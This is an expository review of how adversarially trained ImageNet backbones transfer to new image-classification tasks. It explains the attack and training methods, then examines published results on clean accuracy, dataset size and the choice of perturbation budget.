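# Transfer of adversarially robust ImageNet backbones to downstream tasks

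## What is an adversarially robust backbone, and how is it reused?

People who build image-recognition systems usually start with a neural network already trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They keep the part that turns an image into a list of numerical features, called the backbone, and adapt it to a new task, such as telling aircraft models apart. An adversarially robust backbone comes from a network whose ImageNet training included images deliberately altered to make it fail, so that it learned to resist such alterations. Researchers developed this kind of training for security. When the backbone is reused for another task, the adapted network's accuracy on ordinary images and its resistance to attack are separate questions.

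### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these altered images adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly, and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. The altered photographs look the same as the originals to a person, but AlexNet labelled every one in a displayed set "ostrich". These changes are far from random. In tests on handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% after the researchers added so much random noise that a person could hardly read the digits. Much smaller adversarial changes reduced accuracy to zero.

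In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Suppose a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, and an attacker changes every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the unit's output. The output then rises by εmn. The change to each input can be invisible, but n exceeds 100,000 for a photograph, so the rise can be large. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies this idea in a single step. It changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph by altering pixel values by about the smallest amount an 8-bit image can record.

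To compare networks, researchers have to fix how much the attacker may change an image. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it only makes sense together with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of ε = 4/255 lets the attacker move every red, green and blue value in the image by up to 4 steps on the 0–255 scale. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squared differences), so the attacker can spread the change out or concentrate it. On a 224 × 224 colour image with values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a change of roughly 2 steps out of 255 to each of the 150,528 values, or a change from 0 to 1 in nine of them. An ℓ2 budget of 3 and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 are therefore not on the same scale, and a robustness figure is nearly meaningless without its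 norm and budget.

Blur, snow and JPEG compression can also cause wrong predictions, but they are not tailored to the network being tested. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a large benchmark of robust fine-tuning, reports accuracy on images with such natural corruptions separately from accuracy under attack.

### Measuring robustness with PGD and AutoAttack

The most common attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference method for both attack and training. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD works as follows.

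1. Start from the original image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, its sign gives the direction that makes the prediction worse.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: wherever a value has moved further than ε from the original, clip it back to the limit.
5. Go back to the gradient computation, for a fixed number of rounds.

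In symbols, with θ for the network's weights, y for the correct label, L for the loss and Π for the projection,

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

With an ℓ2 budget, the step usually follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change back to length ε if it is longer.

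Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and tested it at ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Clean accuracy was 87.3%. Robust accuracy was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The true worst-case accuracy is at most 45.8%, because an attack can miss perturbations that would fool the network.

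This became a problem because researchers tuned their own attacks on their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in plain PGD, the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of its decisions, so the network can look more robust than it is.

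Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adapt their own step size, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes. The last, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers for all but one, by more than ten points for 13 of them. A robust ImageNet classifier fell from a reported 33.38% to 27.6% at ε = 4/255 in ℓ∞. Adversarially trained models mostly lose a few points, while some other defences lose nearly all of their robust accuracy. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that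 AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark. If a transfer paper reports only PGD, its robust accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst version of each image within the budget. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, write it in the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, here with an ℓ2 budget:

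$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

The outer minimization trains the network against the attack found by the inner maximization. No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates the solution. At every training step, the algorithm attacks the current batch of images using the current weights, then updates the weights on the attacked images as if they were normal data. Danskin's theorem justifies this update when the attack finds the true maximum and the loss is smooth. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarial loss falls steadily anyway.

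Adversarial training takes much more compute than ordinary training because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. With ten steps, training takes about ten times as much compute. Salman and colleagues used three steps for their ImageNet models, which by the same count takes about four times as much.

It also costs clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a network's error under attack into two parts: images it gets wrong anyway, and images it gets right but which lie so close to a decision boundary that an attacker can push them over. Their training loss, TRADES, has a term for each. In the form that *A Guide to Robust Generalization* uses, with f(x) for the network's predicted probabilities and x′ for the attacked image, it is

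$$L_{\mathrm{TRADES}}(x,y) = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\,y\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

The cross-entropy term (CE) trains the model to classify the clean image correctly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much an attack changes the model's prediction, and β sets how heavily the loss penalizes that change. When Zhang and colleagues raised this weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%.

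### Reusing the backbone on a new task

Transfer learning means using what a network learned on one task to do better on another, usually because the new task (the downstream task) has too few labelled images to train on alone. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) works through a typical case with ResNet-18, a small convolutional network with 11,689,512 parameters. Its last layer turns 512 features into scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the rest of the network is the backbone. For the new task, a new linear layer, called the head, replaces the last layer. A head for ten classes has 5,130 parameters. Methods differ in which backbone and head parameters they train.

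Linear probing freezes the backbone and trains only the head. It takes the least compute of the options, and one copy of the backbone can be used for any number of tasks. However, the features learned on ImageNet may not suit the new images, and training the head does not change them. Papers that call this method fixed-feature transfer do not always freeze the whole backbone. Salman and colleagues, for example, froze its weights but let the running statistics in its normalisation layers adapt.

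Full fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them. It takes far more computation and produces a separate full network for each task, but it is usually more accurate on clean images. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) found it more accurate than a classifier on frozen features in 179 of 192 combinations of network and dataset.

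Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is between these. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares four versions on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into every layer. LoRA keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a correction to some of them, where each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices. Visual prompt tuning adds a few trainable vectors to the input of each layer, and bias tuning updates only the constant terms. All four also train the head. These methods mainly save storage, since each new task adds only a small file to a shared backbone.

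Any of these methods can run on clean images only (standard fine-tuning) or with adversarial training on the new task (adversarial fine-tuning). Hua and colleagues write adversarial fine-tuning as the same min-max problem, but minimize only over the trainable parameters. The attack needs the gradient with respect to the image, so it still has to backpropagate through the frozen layers. Freezing the backbone therefore saves much less computation in adversarial fine-tuning than in standard fine-tuning.

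### Why robust backbones looked like a bad choice

In 2020, the best available evidence suggested that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy make better backbones. Kornblith and colleagues had transferred 16 networks, with ImageNet accuracies between 71.6% and 80.8%, to each of 12 image-classification datasets. On a log-odds scale, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new tasks was 0.99 for linear classifiers on frozen features and 0.96 for full fine-tuning.

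Robust networks do badly on that measure. In Salman and colleagues' models, a standard ResNet-50 reaches 75.8% on clean ImageNet images. Adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1 brings this down to 70.4%, and a budget of 3 to 62.8%, well below the weakest network Kornblith and colleagues looked at. A standard ResNet-18, with less than half the parameters, gets 69.8%. Anyone choosing by ImageNet accuracy would take the small standard network over the large robust one without a second thought. (At very small budgets the loss almost disappears: ε = 0.05 gives 75.6%. "Robust" covers a wide range of networks.)

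The case was weaker than a correlation of 0.99 suggests, because Kornblith and colleagues got that figure only after retraining all the networks with the same settings. With publicly available weights, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. They traced this to a few common training choices, such as label smoothing and dropout, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but changed transfer from frozen features by about as much as the gap between their best and worst networks. Two networks with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how useful their features are for other tasks. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) later tested six datasets from practical applications, including camera-trap and satellite images, and found that higher ImageNet accuracy brought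 no consistent gain on several of them.

A training method could lower ImageNet accuracy and still improve the model's features. Salman and colleagues found that robust models matched or beat standard ones in clean accuracy on 12 datasets.

### What "transfers better" can mean

Much confusion in this literature comes from running together three questions about a robust backbone.

- Does it give higher clean accuracy on the new task? Nobody attacks the adapted network here; adversarial training is only a way of getting different features.
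- Does the adapted network resist attack although it saw only clean images of the new task? Whatever robust accuracy it then has is inherited robustness.
- If the developer is going to pay for adversarial fine-tuning anyway, does a robust backbone lead to a better final network than a standard one?

A positive answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, full fine-tuning on clean images could keep a gain in clean accuracy but remove the resistance to attack, and measuring only clean accuracy would not reveal the loss. Listing the possible combinations of pretraining and fine-tuning shows which comparison answers each question.

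| | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard backbone** | Usual practice; the baseline for clean accuracy | All robustness comes from training on the new task |
| **Robust backbone** | Clean accuracy may rise or fall; any robustness is inherited | Robustness can come from both stages |

The difference in clean accuracy down the left column shows how starting from a robust backbone affects accuracy on clean images after standard fine-tuning. Inherited robustness is the robust accuracy in the bottom-left cell alone, where a robust backbone gets standard fine-tuning. The differences in clean and robust accuracy down the right column show how starting from a robust backbone affects the results of adversarial fine-tuning.

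Hua and colleagues also compare along the bottom row. They adapt the same robust backbone once with clean images and once adversarially, and attribute the difference in robust accuracy to adversarial fine-tuning. This is a reasonable way to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the backbone, but it does not replace the comparison down the right column, between standard and robust backbones that are both fine-tuned adversarially. A robust backbone might lose almost all its robustness in standard fine-tuning and still be a much better starting point for adversarial fine-tuning than a standard one.

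## Do robust ImageNet models reach higher accuracy on new tasks?

Salman and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of robust and standard backbones after standard fine-tuning, and found that the robust ones usually do as well or better. The gains are very large for linear probing on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two datasets of tiny photographs. On most other datasets the gains are modest or negligible, and some of the modest ones may come from the comparison method. Below, "accuracy" means clean accuracy.

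### The comparison on 12 datasets

Salman and colleagues used ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two WideResNets (WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4), which are ResNet-50s with layers two and four times as wide. For each architecture, they trained one standard ImageNet network and nine robust ones, with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They then transferred these networks to 12 classification datasets, whose training sets range from 2,040 images (Flowers) to 75,750 (Food).

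For every dataset they looked for the best standard backbone and the best robust backbone. The two could differ in architecture, and the robust one could have any of the nine budgets. Picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates how good it is, so they measured the winners again with new random seeds. These are their averages over ten runs, in per cent:

| Dataset | Linear probing: standard | Robust | Gain | Full fine-tuning: standard | Robust | Gain |
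|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 5.72 | 86.19 | 86.26 | 0.07 |
| Birdsnap (birds) | 48.40 | 50.75 | 2.35 | 75.90 | 76.41 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 14.21 | 97.72 | 98.70 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 21.08 | 86.20 | 89.22 | 3.02 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 90.01 | 92.54 | 2.53 | 94.85 | 95.67 | 0.82 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 82.87 | 85.16 | 2.29 | 86.54 | 87.92 | 1.38 |
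| Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 6.81 | 91.37 | 91.37 | 0.00 |
| DTD (textures) | 70.32 | 70.38 | 0.06 | 76.11 | 77.05 | 0.94 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 0.22 | 97.13 | 96.94 | −0.19 |
| Food | 65.73 | 69.32 | 3.59 | 88.61 | 89.10 | 0.49 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 0.16 | 94.43 | 94.36 | −0.07 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 2.78 | 63.90 | 64.97 | 1.07 |
| **Mean** | | | **5.15** | | | **0.75** |
| **Mean without CIFAR** | | | **2.65** | | | **0.50** |

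In linear probing, the robust backbone is more accurate on all 12 datasets, but the two CIFAR datasets account for more than half of the total gain. After full fine-tuning, it is clearly ahead on eight and tied on Aircraft, Cars, Flowers and Pets. The claim that robust models transfer better is true of these averages, but the advantage is mostly in linear probing and comes largely from CIFAR.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published Salman and colleagues' paper, called the improvement marginal and noted that many datasets gain less than half a point. After full fine-tuning, five of the 12 datasets gain less than that. The reviewer's judgment is a little harsh on the CIFAR results, because a small gain can remove a large share of the remaining errors when accuracy is already high. The 0.98-point gain on CIFAR-10 removes 43% of the errors, and the 3.02-point gain on CIFAR-100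 removes 22%.

Transfer method affects accuracy far more than the choice of backbone does. Switching a standard backbone from linear probing to full fine-tuning adds 18 points on average, and on all 12 datasets a fully fine-tuned standard backbone beats a robust one with only a new head trained. A robust backbone is therefore mainly attractive when the backbone has to stay frozen.

### One standard backbone against nine robust ones

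For each architecture, this comparison includes nine robust networks and only one standard network, so robust training has more chances to do well. Rerunning the transfer with new random seeds only partly corrects for this, because it reuses the same pretrained networks, and a robust network that happens to suit a dataset will suit it again. Salman and colleagues seem to have pretrained just one network for each architecture and budget.

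Luck of this kind can change accuracy by a point or two. ResNet-50 backbones trained at the three smallest budgets, ε = 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, reach 70.2%, 67.5% and 68.2% in linear probing on DTD, although budgets this small should give nearly interchangeable networks. At 0.01, an attacker who uses the whole budget on one colour value in one pixel can change it by only about 2.5 steps out of 255. Other cases are stranger, such as the WRN-50-4 trained at ε = 0.5, which gets 38.8% on Cars, about ten points below the networks trained at the next smaller and next larger budgets.

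A stricter test is to compare robust and standard backbones of the same architecture. Salman and colleagues published the accuracy of every network, so the gains in linear probing are easy to work out:

| Architecture | CIFAR-100, best budget | Mean of the ten non-CIFAR datasets, best budget for each | Mean of all 12 datasets at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 21.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
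| WRN-50-2 | 20.5 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| WRN-50-4 | 23.4 | 3.8 | 4.7 |

The CIFAR gains easily pass this test, since they are about the same size in all four architectures and far too large to be luck. The gains on Aircraft, Cars and Caltech-101 also look real, at 1.7 points or more in every architecture. But across the ten datasets outside CIFAR, the three narrower architectures gain only about a point on average, even with the best of nine budgets chosen for each dataset after the fact. For ResNet-50, no single budget used for every dataset would gain more than 0.6 points on average.

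Adversarial training with a budget of 0.01 raises WRN-50-4's linear-probing accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 57.7% to 72.9%, but has little effect on the other architectures. WRN-50-4's ImageNet accuracy hardly changes (77.9% to 78.0%). Its transfer accuracy also rises with full fine-tuning, by an average of 0.75 points over the 12 datasets, which is as large as the entire headline gain.

Very wide networks may benefit from even a trace of adversarial training, but a budget of 0.01 is so small that an unlucky training run, or some other difference in how this one standard network was produced, seems at least as likely an explanation. Kornblith and colleagues had already found that small training choices can greatly change transfer from frozen features while barely affecting ImageNet accuracy. Training a few more standard WRN-50-4s would settle the question. This matters because the best robust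 backbone for linear probing is a WRN-50-4 on all 12 datasets. If a second standard WRN-50-4 did as well as the ε = 0.01 network, the headline gain outside CIFAR would fall from about 2.7 points to about 0.6.

### Separating accuracy from robustness

Salman and colleagues explain how a network that is worse at ImageNet could be a better backbone by proposing that ImageNet accuracy and robustness each help transfer, and that adversarial training increases robustness but lowers accuracy. If so, the more accurate of two equally robust networks should transfer better, and so should the more robust of two equally accurate ones.

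To test the role of accuracy, they trained six further architectures at ε = 3. ImageNet accuracy ranged from 66.1% for DenseNet-161 to 41.0% for MNASNet. After full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the six networks ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, with accuracies from 98.7% to 96.0%. A straight line fitted to the six points has an R² of 0.97 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.79 for standard versions of the same architectures. So the old rule that more accurate ImageNet models transfer better also seems to hold among robust models when ε is fixed.

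The correlation is less consistent on datasets other than CIFAR. For the robust networks, R² is 0.99 on Caltech-256, but it is lower than for the standard networks on Caltech-101, Cars, Flowers and Pets. On Flowers it is only 0.38, and the robust MNASNet reaches just 27% accuracy. Six data points are also few for estimating a correlation.

In the same experiment, the robust version of each architecture beats the standard version in all 12 cases on the two CIFAR datasets, but in only one of 30 cases on the other five datasets. Accuracy on most datasets is higher with a budget well below 3, so this is not the fairest test of robust backbones. Still, it shows that the CIFAR advantage is not limited to ResNets and that a strongly robust backbone can easily be the worse choice on other datasets.

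A ResNet-50 trained at ε = 1 and a standard ResNet-18 have nearly the same published ImageNet accuracy, about 70%, so comparing them helps in judging the role of robustness. In linear probing, the robust network is more accurate on eight of the 12 datasets, including by 22.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 4.8 on Caltech-101. It is less accurate by 2.9 points on DTD and 1.7 on Pets. On balance this fits the proposal, but the robust network is also much larger and provides more features to the linear head, so robustness may not explain the whole gain.

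### Does width help robust backbones more?

Earlier work had found that making a network deeper improves transfer but making it wider hurts. Salman and colleagues report that robust backbones keep improving with width, while standard ones level off or get worse. In linear probing on CIFAR-100, for example, standard ResNet-50s get 57.9% accuracy at normal width, 60.1% at double width and 57.7% at quadruple width. Robust ones with ε = 3 get 79.4%, 80.6% and 81.1%.

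A NeurIPS reviewer of Salman and colleagues objected that four data points are too few for a general conclusion, and that wider networks are also more complex, so width may not be the cause. The individual accuracies give another reason for doubt. Over all 12 datasets, the first doubling of width adds 0.8 points for standard backbones and 1.0 for those at ε = 3. The two groups clearly differ only at the second doubling, where standard backbones lose 1.2 points and robust ones gain 1.2. Robust backbones do benefit from width in these experiments, but the claim that standard ones do not depends on a single network, the standard WRN-50-4 that looked suspicious above.

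### Small datasets and short training

The evidence for robust backbones is stronger when labelled images are scarce. In *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020) compared one standard and three robust ResNet-50s on six datasets, varying the number of training images from 100 to the full dataset and fine-tuning 14,400 models in total. Their most successful robust backbone, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, has an ImageNet accuracy of 57.9%, against 76.1% for the standard one.

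Their transfer method lies between linear probing and full fine-tuning. They froze the early layers and retrained the head together with the last zero, one, three or nine blocks of the network, where each block holds three convolutional layers. With three blocks, the accuracies of the standard and the robust backbone (standard → robust) were as follows:

| Dataset | 100 images | 400 | 3,200 | 25,600 | All |
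|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.5 → 51.9 | 66.8 → 71.7 | 83.8 → 87.6 | 93.9 → 94.9 | 95.4 → 95.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.0 → 8.5 | 18.6 → 21.7 | 51.5 → 56.9 | 75.1 → 75.7 | 78.5 → 79.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5 → 37.9 | 37.3 → 62.0 | 74.3 → 85.6 | 92.2 → 94.4 | 95.3 → 96.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 66.1 → 71.8 | 78.8 → 82.1 | 88.0 → 89.4 | 93.4 → 93.2 | 94.5 → 94.7 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 34.3 → 51.8 | 52.5 → 71.7 | 81.4 → 89.7 | 97.0 → 97.5 | 98.1 → 98.4 |
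| MNIST (digits) | 68.7 → 83.8 | 88.1 → 94.3 | 96.4 → 98.1 | 99.1 → 99.3 | 99.2 → 99.4 |
| **Mean gain** | **9.4** | **10.2** | **5.3** | **0.7** | **0.4** |

The accuracy gain from robust backbones averages about ten points with a few hundred training images and nearly disappears with tens of thousands. On SVHN, a robust backbone trained on 400 images matches a standard one trained on 1,600. Utrera and colleagues ran each model only once on the full datasets, so the differences of less than a point in the last column are weak evidence. Transfer is also mostly no longer useful with that much data, since a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on all of SVHN, KMNIST or MNIST beats both pretrained backbones.

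Robust backbones also learn the new task faster. In training runs of 150 passes through 3,200 images, the robust backbone was more accurate on all six datasets after both 11 and 21 passes, with the largest leads on SVHN and KMNIST. Each pass takes the same compute for both backbones. Only the adversarial pretraining takes extra compute, and developers can avoid this by downloading a published robust model.

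Retraining one or three blocks worked better than retraining only the head or retraining nine blocks, which is more than half of the network. This held on all six datasets and for the standard backbone too. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did best with fewer retrained blocks than the other datasets.

All six datasets consist of tiny images, and three are greyscale. Utrera and colleagues therefore tested robust backbones on the kind of data where Salman and colleagues saw their largest gains. Their results do not show whether a robust backbone would help as much with 400 photographs of birds or cars.

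### Replications and failures elsewhere

The CIFAR result replicates well. In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained backbones on all of ImageNet and on a 10% sample, then fitted only the last layer to the new task. With the 10% sample, adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 1 raised accuracy from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. They also used a standard network to label the other 90% of ImageNet and trained new backbones on the combined data. Adversarial training still added 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 on CIFAR-100, so it does more than make up for a shortage of pretraining data.

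Other datasets gave mixed results. Terzi, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, trained linear classifiers on a published robust ResNet-50 with a budget of 3. Against a standard ResNet-50 it won on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, MNIST and SVHN, and lost on five sets of more detailed photographs:

| Dataset | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
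| SVHN | 50.46 | 76.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.72 | 93.78 |
| MNIST | 93.91 | 98.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.38 | 90.09 |
| Flowers | 95.48 | 93.15 |
| Cars | 50.12 | 40.47 |
| Indoor scenes | 72.84 | 63.06 |
| Birds | 53.58 | 35.91 |
| Dogs | 88.39 | 66.25 |

Terzi and colleagues attribute the losses to the datasets' similarity to ImageNet. The dog photographs, for instance, come from ImageNet, so the standard features already fit them. These results are consistent with those of Salman and colleagues, whose ResNet-50 at ε = 3 is less accurate than the standard one on nine of 12 datasets in linear probing. But Salman and colleagues could switch to a smaller ε whenever a large one did badly. Someone who uses one strongly robust backbone for every task should expect results more like those of Terzi and colleagues.

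Terzi and colleagues also found that the linear-probing advantage can nearly disappear when slightly more of the network is retrained. They pretrained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 instead of ImageNet and transferred them to SVHN. When they retrained only the head and the normalisation layer before it, the robust backbone reached 70.6% and the standard one 55.6%. When they retrained the normalisation layers throughout the network, which contain very few weights, the scores were 91.3% and 91.1%. With full fine-tuning, both reached 96.6%. The standard backbone evidently had useful features for reading house numbers, which needed only a slight adjustment to become usable.

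The pattern is similar when there are few labelled images per class. *An empirical study of pretrained representations for few-shot classification* (Ramalho, Sousbie and Peluchetti, 2019) tested two robust and five non-robust backbones on 14 datasets, with one to 20 images per class. The robust backbones did better on handwritten characters (Omniglot), MNIST, SVHN and DTD. Their accuracy was lower on ImageNet, CIFAR and specialised photographs such as birds, cars and flowers. The CIFAR and DTD results conflict with those of Salman and colleagues, who found large gains on CIFAR and, at high budgets, clear losses on DTD. The networks that Ramalho and colleagues compared differed in size and architecture as well as robustness.

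The clearest contrary finding predates all of these results. In *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), Shafahi and colleagues found that a standard source model can give higher accuracy on the new task than a robust one, including in transfer from ImageNet to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Utrera and colleagues point out that this study used an ℓ∞ budget of 5 (on the 0–255 scale), whereas an ℓ2 budget of 3 gives the opposite result. This can't be the full explanation, because Utrera and colleagues' own backbone with an ℓ∞ budget of 4 also slightly beats the standard one on both full CIFAR sets, and it is hard to see why raising the budget from 4 to 5 should reverse the outcome. Some other difference in the experiments is probably responsible.

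Weakly robust backbones give small accuracy gains in unsupervised domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled images of one kind and unlabelled images of another, such as product photographs and webcam pictures. In *Adversarial Robustness for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2021), replacing the standard backbone with a robust one (budgets between 0.01 and 0.5) raised accuracy from 88.31% to 88.60% on the Office-31 dataset and from 67.91% to 68.27% on Office-Home. Using weakly robust networks as teachers during adaptation raised accuracy more, to 90.15% on Office-31 and 70.03% on Office-Home.

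There seems to be no published test of whether robust ImageNet backbones improve clean accuracy on medical scans or satellite images. The closest medical evidence comes from *Transferability and Adversarial Training in Automatic Classification of the Electrocardiogram*, which pretrained networks on one collection of electrocardiograms and fine-tuned them on another to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Adversarial pretraining raised the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect) from 0.685 to 0.732, and the network needed about a quarter of the new data to match normal pretraining. This agrees with the SVHN result on small datasets, but both stages used heart recordings, so it is only indirect evidence about moving from ImageNet photographs to X-rays.

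## How do the attack strength and norm used in pretraining affect transfer?

The pretraining attack strength that gives the best clean accuracy depends mainly on the new task's images. Backbones pretrained against strong attacks do best on tiny images enlarged to ImageNet size, while those pretrained against very weak attacks or none usually do best on ordinary photographs. Robustness to attack depends mainly on whether the backbone was pretrained against attacks as strong as the ones it will face.

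### Clean accuracy at each ℓ2 budget

Salman and colleagues pretrained at nine ℓ2 budgets: 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 3 and 5. Here is the clean accuracy of their ResNet-50s in linear probing at six of them, in per cent, with the standard network as ε = 0:

| Dataset | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 94.2 |
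| CIFAR-100 | 57.9 | 63.1 | 71.3 | 74.2 | 77.1 | 79.4 | 78.2 |
| Aircraft | 37.3 | 39.7 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 37.7 |
| Birdsnap | 48.4 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 47.5 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 31.0 |
| Caltech-101 | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 | 87.4 | 84.4 |
| Caltech-256 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 81.5 | 81.2 | 79.7 | 75.4 | 71.1 |
| Cars | 44.5 | 46.7 | 45.0 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| DTD | 68.1 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 57.7 |
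| Flowers | 91.3 | 91.1 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 83.9 |
| Food | 65.5 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 64.2 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| Pets | 90.9 | 91.2 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 |
| SUN397 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 52.2 | 53.4 | 51.9 | 49.3 | 46.8 |
| **Mean without CIFAR** | **67.2** | **67.8** | **67.1** | **67.2** | **66.0** | **61.6** | **58.1** |

On the two CIFAR datasets, accuracy rises steadily up to a perturbation budget of 3, then falls slightly. On the other ten datasets, average accuracy barely changes up to a budget of 0.5, but at a budget of 5 it is nine points below the standard network's.

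Salman and colleagues report that the best perturbation budget is 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, and that values about ten times smaller work better on most other datasets. The CIFAR-100 value comes from full fine-tuning, where a budget of 1 beats 3 in three of the four architectures, by at most 0.6 points. In linear probing, 3 is best for CIFAR-100 in all four.

"Ten times smaller" may understate the difference. Across the 40 combinations of the ten other datasets and four architectures, linear probing works best with a budget of 0.1 or less in 24, a budget between 0.25 and 1 in eight, and the standard network in eight. Budgets of 3 and 5 are never best. Exactly which budget is best matters little, though, where the curve is this flat.

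A badly chosen budget hurts transfer much less with full fine-tuning than with linear probing. With a budget of 5, the ResNet-50 loses an average of 3.3 points on the ten datasets after full fine-tuning, compared with 9.1 in linear probing. On Birdsnap, it loses 2.3 points rather than 17.4. Evidently, the network can use the new task's images to relearn most of what strong adversarial training removes from the features.

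### The granularity hypothesis

Salman and colleagues suggest that birds need a smaller budget than CIFAR because the differences between their classes are smaller, a property they call granularity. They illustrate this with an artificial two-class task in which a single pixel is 0 in one class and δ in the other, and every other pixel is zero.

A standard backbone can separate these classes however small δ is, but a robust backbone has learned to ignore changes of length up to ε. If δ is smaller than ε, the robust backbone ignores the change that turns an image of one class into an image of the other, so it produces the same features for both and no head can tell them apart. (The paper describes the classes as looking inseparable "to the standard model", which must be a slip, because the argument only works for the robust one.) Tasks whose classes differ by smaller amounts therefore need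 a smaller ε in pretraining.

Real backbones are less strict than this. Adversarial training rewards stable ImageNet predictions, which do not require every feature to be stable. It also makes those predictions only partly stable. The ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 3 still correctly classifies 37% of the images in Birdsnap, which has 500 bird species.

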